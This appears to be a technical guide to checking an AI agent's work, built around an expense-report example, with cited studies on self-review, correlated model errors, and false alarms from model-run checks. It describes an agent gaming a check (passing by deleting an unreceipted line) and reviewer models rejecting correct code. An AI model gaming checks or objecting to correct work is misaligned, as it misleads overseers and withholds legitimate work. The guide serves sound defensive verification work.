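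| Fresh context with the output only | 27% | 32% |

The fresh review of the output alone reliably beat a second review in the same session on a score that combines both columns. Its lead over a single review in the same session could be chance. Song first reported a clear advantage over both, but narrowed the claim after excluding one run with unverifiable records. The same-session reviews were also in Korean and the fresh ones in English, so language could explain some of the difference.

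The planted errors may also have hidden some of the benefit. Claude had not reasoned its way to those errors, and Khullar and colleagues found that judging in the same context did harm mainly when the model judged its own work. Overall, the evidence supports using a fresh context for a second review, but the improvement over a single review in the same session could range from none to substantial.

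A fresh checker still needs the task instructions. Given only an expense report, it can't apply the company's rule that conversions must use the exchange rate on the day of purchase. Song's fresh reviewer did somewhat worse when it was given the original request, but that difference could also be due to chance. For a check against requirements, it makes sense to supply the instructions and source documents and leave out only the reasoning that led to the draft.

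### Self-preference

A fresh context still uses the same model, which may prefer its own style or way of reasoning. Researchers usually measure this self-preference by asking a model to choose between its own answer and another model's. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) looked at cases where the judge's own answer was worse, then replaced it with an equally poor answer from a third model. The judges often chose that answer too. On average, about 90% of the measured self-preference came from the judges' difficulty with questions they had failed themselves, not from preference for their own work.

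Some preference remained, especially in larger models. On one set of exam questions, Llama 3.3 70B was 23 percentage points more likely to choose its own wrong answer than another model's. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even without knowing who had written it. The judges favoured answers from models in their own family by about the same amount. Removing the scoring rubric did not weaken the effect, so a rubric alone does not prevent self-preference when a model ranks whole answers. Self-preference presumably has less effect on a pass-or-fail question about one receipt.

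### Using a different model

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open models as solvers and checkers. It measured the gain from a check as the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. In the earlier check on 100 expense reports, 72 of the 77 accepted reports were right (about 93.5%), compared with 80 of all 100 (80%), so the gain is about 13.5 percentage points.

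Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking those of other model families. Checkers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's. Qwen3, a strong reasoning family, gained almost nothing from self-checks, perhaps because it already checks while it solves. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of its solutions, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

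Checks also helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with factual questions, where checking an answer takes roughly the same knowledge as giving it. This fits the causes listed above, since a second look can catch an arithmetic slip but can't provide a missing fact.

The advantage of checking across families may arise partly because a strong model that checks other families often judges weaker models, whose errors Zhou and colleagues found easier to detect. On *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own solutions. This may be because those errors were harder to see, rather than because Gemini was checking its own work, since GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker checker, could not identify errors in the stronger models' solutions.

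A different checker must therefore also be capable. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) found in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* that Mistral-7B did better on all 12 tests of bias and toxicity with feedback from another model than when it corrected itself without feedback. But the feedback came from a much larger DeepSeek model, so that model's strength, and not only its independence, may explain the result.

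Models from different companies also make many of the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. In a small exploratory test in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models from OpenAI and Anthropic all failed the same 6 of 46 science questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models share more of their errors, so the overlap may grow as models improve.

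### A misread currency rule

Suppose the agent writes 100 expense reports and uses the wrong day's exchange rate in 10 of them because it misreads the company's rule. The checker is the same model and misreads the rule in the same 10 reports, so it passes all 10. Another 10 reports contain unrelated slips, such as a mistyped amount, and each run of the check catches half of the remaining slips.

| Runs of the check | Misread rule, still undetected | Other slips, still undetected | Total undetected |
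|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 10 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 1.25 | 11.25 |
| Many | 10 | Almost 0 | About 10 |

Repeating the check removes only errors that it sometimes catches. The misread rule still affects 10% of the reports after any number of runs, because every run applies the same wrong rule. Repeating a real check would also remove the other slips more slowly than this, since a model that misses a slip once is more likely to miss it again.

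A different model helps to the extent that it misreads the rule in different reports. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models are wrong together:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. If each model misreads the rule in 10% of reports, the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

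| Checker | Its error rate | ρ | Both misread the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same misreading | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Different model, same family | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Different family | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| More accurate model, same family | 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |
| Fully independent checker | 10% | 0 | 1% |

Gorbett and colleagues measured the average correlations of 0.36 and 0.26 by having 15 open models judge true and false statements and reading their judgments from internal activations. The error rates are invented for this example. With these numbers, halving the checker's error rate helps more than switching to a model from another family.

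In the study itself, switching model families helped even less. The share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second way of reading the activations it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A checker should therefore be chosen at least as much for its accuracy on the task as for who made it.

For the currency rule, the simpler remedy is to write the rule into the check: "convert each amount at the rate for the date on its receipt". A script can then look up the rate and convert the amount. But if the agent has misread the rule and writes the script from that reading, the script will apply the wrong rate every time and the check will still pass.

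### Five options and what they cost

The following options run roughly from the least independent of the generator to the most.

| Option | Cost | What it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same context | Least set-up, but the whole session stays in the input | Slips that a second look catches | All four causes of shared error |
| Fresh context without the reasoning | One more session, with the task and sources supplied again | The influence of earlier reasoning and of apparent authorship | Missing knowledge, a repeated misreading, some self-preference |
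| Questions answered without the output in view | Usually one call per question, plus a comparison with the output | Copying the draft's answer | Missing knowledge, a repeated misreading |
| Different model | Fees for a second model, and possibly sending data to another company | Gaps and preferences peculiar to the first model | Errors that both models share |
| Code | Time to write, test and maintain it, but little per run | The model's judgment during the check | Mistakes in the rule, the code or the data it reads |

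A check in a fresh context need not cost more than one in the same context. Song estimates that a fresh review processes about 5,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), compared with more than 50,000 in a typical working session. Staying in the same context can also save money, because the software can reuse computation from the session, but Khullar and colleagues warn that the check will probably be worse.

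For the third option, the builder has to change the question so that it doesn't reveal the draft's answer. For example, the builder can ask "Which currency is on receipt 7?" instead of "Is the euro on line 7 right?" and use code to compare the reply with the report. The factored version of Chain-of-Verification works on the same principle.

A builder can also combine the options within one check. For the expense report, code can convert the currencies and add up the total, a fresh context can read the creased receipts, and a different model can answer the questions that the first model often gets wrong. To identify those questions, the builder needs a sample of the agent's real errors, since planted errors can make a check look better than it is.

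## Writing a check for each known error

The six questions for the expense report came from a record of earlier mistakes. Building such a list takes six steps: collecting failed outputs, sorting them by error type, counting each type, writing a check for each frequent or serious type, deciding whether code or a model will run the check, and writing the message that tells the agent what to fix.

### Finding and counting the error types

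Singh, Yadav and Blanco (2026), in *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization*, automated the first three steps. They had a model attempt each problem in a set with known answers five times, because a model can fail the same problem in different ways, and kept every wrong solution. A second model then read the failures in batches of six. For each failure, it had to find the first mistake in the reasoning, describe it, explain how it led to the wrong answer and assign it to a category, reusing an existing one where possible. The researchers then dropped every category that appeared in only one problem and, of the rest, kept the ten with the most failures.

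A builder can do the same by hand. Suppose an accountant finds 50 errors in the agent's past expense reports and estimates what each type costs the company.

| Error type | Count | Cost of one error | Count × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented vendor | 1 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Duplicate line | 5 | $80 | $400 |
| Missing receipt | 12 | $25 | $300 |
| Wrong total | 8 | $30 | $240 |
| Date outside the trip | 4 | $40 | $160 |
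| Wrong currency | 10 | $15 | $150 |
| Wrong category | 4 | $2 | $8 |
| One-off errors | 6 | Varies | Not estimated |

Singh and colleagues' rule would drop the invented-vendor error, which occurred only once. That makes sense when every wrong answer is equally bad, but here the rarest error may be the most expensive. One case is too few to estimate how often it happens, but the possible cost justifies a check. Checks for the first six types cover 40 of the 50 errors (80%). A seventh check, for wrong categories, would raise coverage to 88% but prevent very little loss.

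Some of these errors may not need a check. Singh and colleagues turned the ten categories into advice in the generator's prompt, without writing any checks, and this raised GPT-4.1 mini's average accuracy on six test sets from 66.1% to 69.1%. So it is worth adding an instruction first, then collecting new failures and writing checks for the errors that remain.

### Choosing between code and a model

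Each check should cover one thing. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), which uses model-written checklists in training, recommends items that are atomic, necessary and directly verifiable. "Does every line have a receipt and the right currency?" is not atomic, because a failure could mean a missing receipt or a wrong currency. "Does the report look professional?" is neither necessary nor directly verifiable.

Code is better for checks that depend on values a program can read, such as sums, dates and file names. A model is needed when the check involves interpreting language or an image. Many systems use both. *AgentFixer* (Mulian, Galanti and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 tools for finding faults in agents and their use on IBM's CUGA, an agent for office software and websites. The "system prompt" in the table is the standing instructions that a model receives with every task.

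| What the tools look for | Tools | Run by |
|---|---|---|
| User input that breaks the system prompt's requirements | 3 | Model |
| Contradictions, gaps and bad examples in the system prompt | 4 | Model |
| Output that breaks the system prompt's requirements | 3 | Model |
| Strange or endlessly repeated characters | 2 | Code |
| Python syntax errors | 1 | Code |
| Facts that changed between the input and the output | 1 | Code |
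| Actions that don't match the stated reasoning | 1 | Model |

Four of the tools check the agent's instructions rather than its work. For instance, some of the agent's worked examples contradicted its guidelines, and the researchers corrected them. After these and other prompt changes, the share of 204 web tasks the agent solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 47% to 52% with GPT-4o, from 38% to 46% with Llama 4 and from 35% to 42% with Mistral Medium. These gains came from better prompts, so they don't show how well the tools would check each new output.

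The tools were also very sensitive. Mulian and colleagues report flag rates of 64% to 88% and say that many flagged issues, especially minor ones, caused no failure. A builder could use such flags to decide what to improve, but could not block every flagged output.

Code and models also tend to miss different errors. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) took correct records of agents working with simulated patient files and planted one error in each of 416 copies. Ghafouri then tested whether a rule-based checker and six models could find the errors.

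| Planted error | Detected by code | Detected by most of the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 100% | 100% |
| Required laboratory test skipped | 100% | 95% |
| Action reported but not carried out | 100% | 90% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 100% | 85% |
| Laboratory value misreported | 70% | 35% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 0% | 100% |
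| All errors | 71% | 87% |

Together, the rule-based checker and the models detected 97% of the errors. The checker missed every wrong medical code, while the models often missed misreported values. The checker's false-alarm rate is unknown because the only correct records Ghafouri used had already passed it.

Code can also run first and leave only the unclear cases to a model. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested ways of finding invented or inaccurate references in scientific papers. GPT-5.1 alone flagged 84% of the bad references and 41% of the good ones. When it could search databases itself, it flagged 97% of the bad references and 48% of the good ones, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found no match. When a rule-based program looked up every reference first and passed only the uncertain ones to GPT-5.1, the two together flagged 97% of the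 bad references and only 4% of the good ones. The researchers developed that program alongside the benchmark, so it may do less well on other references.

### Two checks for the expense report

The check on the total needs only code. It assumes that each line already has an amount in the company's currency, and it adds the amounts in cents to avoid rounding errors.

```
check_total(report):
    sum = 0
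    for each line in report:
        if line.cents is missing or not a number:
            return NO RESULT, "Line {line.number} has no readable amount."
        sum = sum + line.cents

    if sum == report.total_cents:
        return PASS, "The lines add up to {sum}."

    return FAIL, "The lines add up to {sum}, but the stated total is
        {report.total_cents}. Compare the lines with the receipts
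        before changing either figure."
```

The third outcome, "no result", keeps an unreadable amount from counting as a pass. The failure message doesn't tell the agent to replace the total with the sum, because the total may be right and a line missing. Even this simple check can raise false alarms. If the company converts currencies exactly and rounds only the total, a correct report with ten converted lines could be off by several cents, so the check would need a tolerance.

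The check for a missing receipt needs a model, because receipts come as photographs in many layouts. Its prompt could read as follows.

```
An expense report has a line for {vendor} on {date}.
The receipts in the folder are attached, each with its file name.

List every receipt from this vendor on this date. For each one, give
the file name and copy the vendor, date and amount exactly as printed.
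Write "unreadable" for anything you cannot read.
If there is no such receipt, write "none".
Do not comment on anything else.
```

The prompt leaves out the amount on the expense line, so the model has to find the amount on the receipt. Code then compares the two amounts.

```
check_receipt(line, folder):
    found = ask_model(prompt, line.vendor, line.date, folder)

    if found is "none":
        return FAIL, "Line {line.number}: no receipt from {line.vendor}
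            on {line.date}. Search for the receipt. If you cannot find
            it, mark the line 'no receipt'. Do not delete the line."

    for each receipt in found:
        if receipt.file is not in folder:
            return NO RESULT, "The checker cited a file that does not exist."

    for each receipt in found:
        if receipt.amount == line.amount:
            return PASS, "{receipt.file} shows {receipt.amount}."

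    if any receipt.amount is "unreadable":
        return NO RESULT, "A person should read {receipt.file}."

    return FAIL, "Line {line.number} claims {line.amount}, but the cited
        receipts show {amounts}. Open them and correct the line if needed."
```

Here both amounts are in the receipt's own currency. The check passes only if the cited file exists and the amounts match, and a person can use the citation to confirm the result in seconds. Code can also find duplicates by looking for two lines that cite the same receipt. This duplicate check will wrongly flag a hotel bill that the agent has correctly split into a room and a breakfast. A builder who sees this happen would have to let several lines share a receipt and compare their sum with the receipt's total.

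Leaving the verdict to code also avoids a problem Ghafouri found in a review of 40 cases where a model had judged a faulty record safe. In nine of them, the model's explanation included the contradiction between the reported value and the patient file, but the model still passed the record.

### Matching the repair to the error

A failure message should state which check failed, where the error is, what evidence the check found and what the agent may do about it. The agent needs the last part because the easiest way to pass a check is often wrong. For example, an agent told only that "line 7 has no receipt" could pass the check by deleting line 7.

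Detailed advice seems to help. Singh and colleagues' advice for each error category included a description, specific steps, and a wrong and a right example. When they cut it to one or two sentences per category, average accuracy on two validation sets fell from 66.6% to 64.4%. The advice was in the prompt before the model started work, so the result may not fully apply to messages sent after an error.

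Different errors can also need different actions, not just different messages. *HabitatAgent* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that advises home buyers in Beijing and sorts its failures into three types.

| Failure | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The answer names a property that the search results don't support | Search again for that property |
| No search result meets all the buyer's conditions | Loosen the least important search threshold by 10% and retry |
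| A number or fact contradicts the evidence | Correct only that statement |

The full system correctly answered 95% of 300 questions from real consultations, compared with 87% without the targeted remedies. The researchers tested the system on their own company's data, so its accuracy elsewhere is uncertain. The second remedy also suits only some tasks. A home buyer may accept a slightly longer commute, but an expense agent must not loosen the rule that every line needs a receipt.

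Code can sometimes repair an error without a model revising anything. In *GroundAct*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used models to generate 2,100 simulated rooms and tasks for testing agents, then ran rule-based validators on them.

| Error type | Share of errors | Corrected automatically | How the code corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object name doesn't match any object | 32.4% | 91% | Substitutes the object with the closest meaning |
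| Impossible position | 28.7% | 85% | Checks sizes and adjusts the layout |
| Tool can't do what the task requires | 23.1% | 89% | Looks up what each tool can do |
| Contradictory states | 10.3% | 94% | Keeps the state that the task depends on |
| Other logical errors | 5.5% | 62% | No single method |

Overall, the validators corrected 87.6% of the errors they detected, a figure that excludes the errors they missed. Human reviewers later rejected 15.9% of the scenarios that passed this stage, mostly because the instructions were ambiguous or the task was impossible. Automatic repair can also introduce errors, since the object with the closest meaning may not be the right one for the task. For the expense report, code could safely reformat a date, but it should not pick the most similar receipt for a line that lacks one.

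### Checking claims while the model is still reasoning

The checks described so far run on finished output, when an early mistake may already have affected everything after it. In *Catch It Where It Happens* (November 2026), Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer instead check equations as the model writes them.

The software scans the text for completed equations and passes each one to a computer algebra program. If the equation contains variables, the program substitutes numbers and compares the two sides. The result is "holds", "fails", "not evaluable" or "timeout", and only "fails" interrupts the model. In that case, the software keeps the wrong equation but deletes everything after it. It then adds a sentence in the model's voice that begins "Wait, the line above is not correct" and includes the two unequal values and a statement that the model will redo the step. The model continues from there.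 The software interrupts it at most three times per question.

The researchers tested this on 2,700 problems, which each model attempted five times with the checks and five times without.

| Model | Correct without checks | Correct with checks | Answers interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53.1% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21.8% |

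The models wrote 6–7% more text with the checks on, and each check took about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points on answers where the program flagged an equation, and barely changed on the others. Part of the gain could come from the word "Wait", which Tsui found can prompt models to correct themselves without any other information.

The program checks each equation on its own, without access to the problem, so it can catch a wrong sign but not a misread question, a poor strategy or a correct calculation from a false assumption. It also skips equations that look like definitions or conditions to solve, because flagging "x² + 2x + 1 = 0" as false for most values of x would be a false alarm. An expense agent could use the same approach by checking each currency conversion as soon as it writes the line, before a wrong amount enters the total.

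### How false alarms add up

A list of checks can block many correct outputs even if each check is fairly accurate. If any failed check blocks the output, and the checks raise false alarms independently, then:

share of correct outputs blocked = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Here f is the false-alarm rate of each check and n is the number of checks.

| Checks | 1% false alarms each | 3% false alarms each | 5% false alarms each |
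|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6% | 17% | 26% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% | 40% |
| 20 | 18% | 46% | 64% |

The risk of blocking a correct report depends on how many times the checks run rather than how many checks are on the list. The receipt check runs once for each line, so if it wrongly flags 3% of correct lines, it would block 37% of correct reports with 15 lines.

Real checks may not be independent. If ten checks each misfire on 3% of correct reports, together they block only 3% when they all misfire on the same unusual reports, and 30% when they never misfire on the same one. But independence can be a good approximation. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 model-run checks on the output of MagicSchool, a set of AI tools for schools. Each check looks for one kind of failure, such as bias or a mathematical error. On 2,482 test cases, the individual flag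 rates ranged from 0.04% to 55%. If the checks were independent, they would have flagged 87% of the cases, and they actually flagged 84%. Only 24 of the 4,002 flags pointed to a real failure.

Two checks caused much of the trouble. The check for shallow answers flagged 55% of cases, and the check for signs of AI-style writing flagged 44%. By the same formula, removing those two would have reduced the share of flagged cases from 87% to 48%. A builder should therefore measure each check separately and start with the worst.

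The simplest remedy is to let fewer checks block an output. A check for a minor error can write to a log instead, and exact code checks add few false alarms. If 15 of 20 checks are code that never raises a false alarm and the other five are model checks with a 3% false alarm rate each, the list blocks 14% of correct outputs, compared with 46% if all 20 were model checks.

Another remedy is to give the checker evidence and require it to cite that evidence. In the clinical study, models that saw only the agent's actions flagged 39% of the correct records. When they also saw the data returned from the patient files, they flagged 7% and were much better at telling faulty records from correct ones. Adding the agent's reasoning did not help further overall and made misreported values harder to catch.

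When a model runs the check, it can also help to repeat the check after a failure and reject the output only if both runs fail it. If the runs were independent, a 3% false-alarm rate would fall to 0.09%, but a model often repeats its own mistake. If the second run repeats half of the false alarms, the rate falls only to 1.5%, and ten such checks would still block 14% of correct outputs. Repeating the check also lets through some real errors, because the second run may miss an error that the first run caught.

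Votes from different models are also correlated. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic verifiers, cites a finding that the votes of nine leading models used as judges carry about as much information as two independent votes. Ghafouri measured the share of faulty records flagged minus the share of correct records flagged. The best single model scored 0.81, and combining six models raised this only to 0.85.

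MagicSchool combined several of these remedies. Most of its checks now run up to three to five times and stop as soon as the output passes, so a correct output usually needs only one call. The team also chose the best model for each check and rewrote the instructions so that only clear failures count. Flags fell from 4,002 to 88, and 43 of those were real. The checks still caught all 570 severe failures that the team had written as a test. The team adjusted the checks on the same cases it used to report the results, so new cases may produce more false alarms. Rohlfs and colleagues also warn that catching severe failures is little evidence that the checks catch milder ones, which the new instructions may let through.

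Five other checks, for whether an answer had followed all the instructions in a conversation, never became accurate enough to use. They still flagged 2% to 21% of the test cases. The team concluded that it would be better to choose the most important instructions and write a separate check for each.

### Testing the checks

Before relying on a check, a builder should plant known errors in correct outputs and see whether the check finds them. The best test runs the check on each correct report and on a copy with one change, such as euros in place of pounds on line 7. Ghafouri scores a check by the share of faulty copies it flags minus the share of correct originals it flags, so a check that flags everything scores zero. Models that saw only the agent's final answer scored close to zero because they flagged 56% of the correct records and could not tell them from the faulty ones.

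The test should also include harmless changes, such as reordering the lines or writing 12.5 as 12.50. If the check flags these, it is reacting to the edit rather than to an error. Kumaran and colleagues found that planted errors can be easier to find than real ones, so the test set should also include some of the failures that the builder collected at the start.

Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. One of the MagicSchool checks caught all 12 of its severe failures, but the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate starts at 73.5%. With 79 out of 79, it starts at 95.4%. Similarly, a check that flags none of 100 correct reports could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, ten such checks could together block about 30% of correct reports. It is therefore better to run the entire list on the correct reports and count how many it blocks.

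These tests need repeating whenever the model behind a check changes. At MagicSchool, the vendor upgraded the model that checked factual accuracy, and the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in one day, although the outputs had not gotten worse.

Finally, people should inspect a sample of the outputs that passed. In *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 wrote Korean exam questions and then audited them against eleven criteria, such as whether a question gave away its own answer. Human annotators reviewed 301 questions that had passed all eleven and found defects in 49 (16%), most often poor readability. The rate may be higher than it would be after the audit alone, because the researchers kept only questions that a weaker model had answered wrongly, and the model was more likely to get confusing questions wrong.

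A revised output should go through the entire list again because revision can introduce new faults. In the same study, when GPT-5.5 revised questions that had failed the automatic stage, it fixed at least 64% of the failures on each criterion, but only 20% of the revised questions passed everything, partly because of new faults. Of the 14 questions that people still rejected after a further revision, eight had a fault that the revision had created.

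Other checks have let through very different shares of errors. *Can You Check That?* (2026), a study of network automation, found that 28% to 30% of the log-parsing templates that passed a weak check were wrong. In *MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three people reviewed 50 questions that a model-run check had accepted and 50 that it had rejected, without knowing which were which. They found no fault in any of the accepted questions, although with a sample of 50 the true error rate could still be as high as 7%. But they also found nothing wrong with 21 of the rejected questions, so the check was discarding many good questions, which a builder who inspected only the accepted ones would not notice.

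Each defect that people find in an output that passed the checks should be added to the count of error types, which will show whether to improve an existing check or add a new one.

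## Reviewing the whole output without a list

A list covers only the errors that someone has already seen or imagined. Suppose an employee asks the expense agent to claim for "my usual two days in the London office". The agent finds a receipt for every line, records the currencies correctly and gets the total right, so the report passes all six checks. But the company's travel policy excludes journeys to an employee's usual office, so the company should not pay any of the claim. Checking the lines, receipts and total would not reveal this.

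A reviewer that reads the request, the policy and the report together could notice the problem. The builder can then add a check for it, so a holistic review can also find new items for the list.

### Setting up the review

The simplest reviewer is a fresh session of the same model that sees the original request, the rules, the source documents and the finished output, but not the earlier reasoning. The builder should leave out the list of known errors because it might narrow what the model looks for. For the expense report, the prompt could read as follows.

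```
Below are an employee's request, the company's travel policy, the
receipts and the expense report prepared from them.

Should the company pay this report as it stands? The report may be
entirely correct. If it is, answer "no problem found".

Otherwise, list each problem. For each one, give:
- the line it affects, or "whole report"
- the words in the request, policy or receipts that show the problem
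- what would go wrong if the company paid the report unchanged
- MAJOR if the company would pay a wrong amount or break its policy,
  MINOR for anything else

Leave out any problem that you cannot support with a quotation.
Do not rewrite the report.
```

For the London claim, a good answer would mark the whole report as MAJOR and quote both the employee's request and the policy's exclusion. Software can confirm that the quoted words appear in the request or the policy and discard a finding if they don't. However, the quotation rule may lead the reviewer to drop a sensible objection that no document states, such as that one traveller doesn't need two hotel rooms.

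The builder also has to decide what counts as a pass. A model can find something to say about almost any document, so if every comment blocks the report, few reports will pass. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes a system whose critic rates a plan's problems as NONE, MINOR, MAJOR or CRITICAL. The system revises the plan only if the rating is MAJOR or higher. The same rule can apply to the expense report, which would pass if the reviewer finds no problem rated MAJOR or higher. A reviewer's answer that doesn't follow the format should count as "no result".

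The severity levels need definitions, or the model will supply its own. The sample instructions in Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, a guide to reviewing proposed code changes, reserve "Important" for problems that would break behavior, leak data or breach a policy. They also limit the reviewer to five minor comments. Anthropic's code-review tool sorts its findings by severity but never blocks a change by itself, so a team that wants serious findings to block a change has to set that up.

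### Objections to correct work

Open reviews fail mainly by objecting to correct work. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, March 2026) reports how often this happens when models review code. The study used more than 700 short Python tasks, each with a written requirement, a correct program and a buggy one. Five models judged whether each program met its requirement, without running the code.

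The researchers used three prompts. They asked for only YES or NO in the first, YES or NO with a short explanation in the second, and a verdict in the third, followed by an explanation and corrected code if it was NO. The following results are for GPT-4o on MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), the largest of the three task sets.

| What GPT-4o had to return | Correct programs rejected | Buggy programs accepted |
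|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 184 (35.9%) | 19 (3.7%) |
| Verdict and explanation | 74.1% | 0 |
| Verdict, explanation and fix | 451 (87.9%) | Almost 0 |

Asking for an explanation eliminated the 19 false acceptances but doubled the false rejections. Asking for a fix as well raised the false rejections to 451. GPT-4o was the extreme case. From the shortest prompt to the longest, the share of correct programs rejected rose from 34.7% to 39.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 58.5% to 62.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Mistral Small, asking only for an explanation lowered the share from 60.9% to 47.8%, but also asking for a fix raised it to 74.3%.

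The longest prompt asked for the verdict first, so GPT-4o had not yet written an explanation when it answered NO. The request itself must have shifted the verdict. The second and third steps applied only to a NO, which may have suggested that NO was the expected answer.

Jin and Chen also sorted the explanations for 4,190 wrong rejections. In 48% of them, the stated reason was faulty program logic, often without an example of an input that would make the program fail. Another 14% relied on a requirement the task did not contain, 13% on a boundary error that did not exist, and 12% on a misreading of the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so telling a reviewer to ignore style would remove few false alarms. Jin and Chen suggest making the reviewer cite the requirement and give a concrete failing case. The expense prompt calls for quotations for the same reason.

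Their earlier paper, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), tested two prompts that made the model compare the code with the requirement before judging it. The first had the model list the requirement's obligations and check the code against each. The second had it describe what the program should do, describe what the code did, and compare the two descriptions. On HumanEval, another of the task sets, GPT-4o accepted 52% of correct programs with the plain question, 72% with the list and 85% with the two descriptions. On MBPP, however, the list lowered acceptance from 64% to 48%. The experiment used only correct programs, so it can't show whether either prompt would also let more bugs through.

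A proposed fix can help test an objection. Jin and Chen's filter runs the original program and the "fixed" one on the same tests. If both pass and give the same outputs, or if only the original passes, the filter overturns the rejection. Averaged over the five models, this reduced the false rejection rate on MBPP from 69% to 29%. An expense agent could similarly compare the reviewer's corrected report with the original and drop the objection if no amount, date or vendor has changed.

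### The replication with corrected labels

These rates depend on the benchmark's "correct" programs being correct. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, November 2026) repeated the study with six newer models, but checked the programs first. The MBPP test code defined its assertions but never called them, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. The set's 533 pairs also covered only 91 distinct tasks, so a reviewer that objected to one "correct" program could be marked wrong about six times, even if the objection was right.

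Some tasks had no sound answer. One was to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input, but its example gives 4 for an input of 5, and 4! is 24, which is not divisible by 5.

Farrag corrected the labels in two stages. In the first, an audit, Farrag ran every program against the strongest public tests and removed any whose label did not match the results and any that the tests could not assess. In the second, an adjudication, Farrag compared disputed programs with the written requirements and found 79 "correct" programs that had passed the audit but failed on valid inputs. The table shows the share of correct programs that the models rejected.

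| Study and labels | Verdict only | Explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Replication, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Replication, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Replication, adjudicated labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The last two rows also include Java programs. The adjudicated rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that the models had rejected. The rates exclude programs that fail only at a numeric limit, such as an integer too large for the language to store. If those programs count as correct, the rates are 5.0% and 8.7%.

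The replication confirms the direction of the first result but not its size. All six models rejected more correct programs when they had to explain and fix. With the original labels, the rejection rate rose by a factor of 1.37, close to the first study's 1.45, but the absolute increase was 5.4 percentage points instead of 18.8. With the adjudicated labels, it was 2.2 points. Bad labels explain only part of the difference between the studies, since the newer models rejected about a third as many programs even under the original scoring. The models, their settings and the system prompt all changed, so the cause of the remaining difference is unknown. Farrag did not test GPT-4o, so there is no corrected version of the 451, and that figure is not a sound basis for planning around a current model.

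The models accepted about 1% of buggy programs with either prompt, but the longer prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix, and 93% of the fixes for buggy programs passed the task's tests. In 100 programs of which 10 are buggy, using the longer prompt would add about two false alarms and yield about nine working fixes. Among programs that still counted as correct after adjudication, 29% of the proposed fixes failed the tests or did not run, so an agent should test a fix before applying it.

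If software will read only the verdict, it makes sense to ask only for a verdict. If a fix is also needed, a second call can ask for it after a rejection, so that the request for a fix can't influence the verdict. Farrag did not test this two-call approach.

### How often a rejection is wrong

As with the expense reports, a larger share of rejections are wrong when defects are rarer. The table applies Farrag's adjudicated rates for the longer prompt to 100 programs.

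| Buggy programs | Buggy programs rejected | Correct programs rejected | Rejections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 29.8 | 4.1 | 12.1% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 5.3 | 34.7% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 5.8 | About 85% |

Running the review again would remove only some of these false alarms. Of 167 rejections of programs that the audit had labelled correct, 28 became acceptances on a second sample and the other 139 (83%) stayed the same. Some of the 167 programs turned out to be defective, so not all 28 changes were improvements.

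A stronger reviewer made a larger difference. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the correct programs when it had to explain and fix, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%. Both figures use the audited labels.

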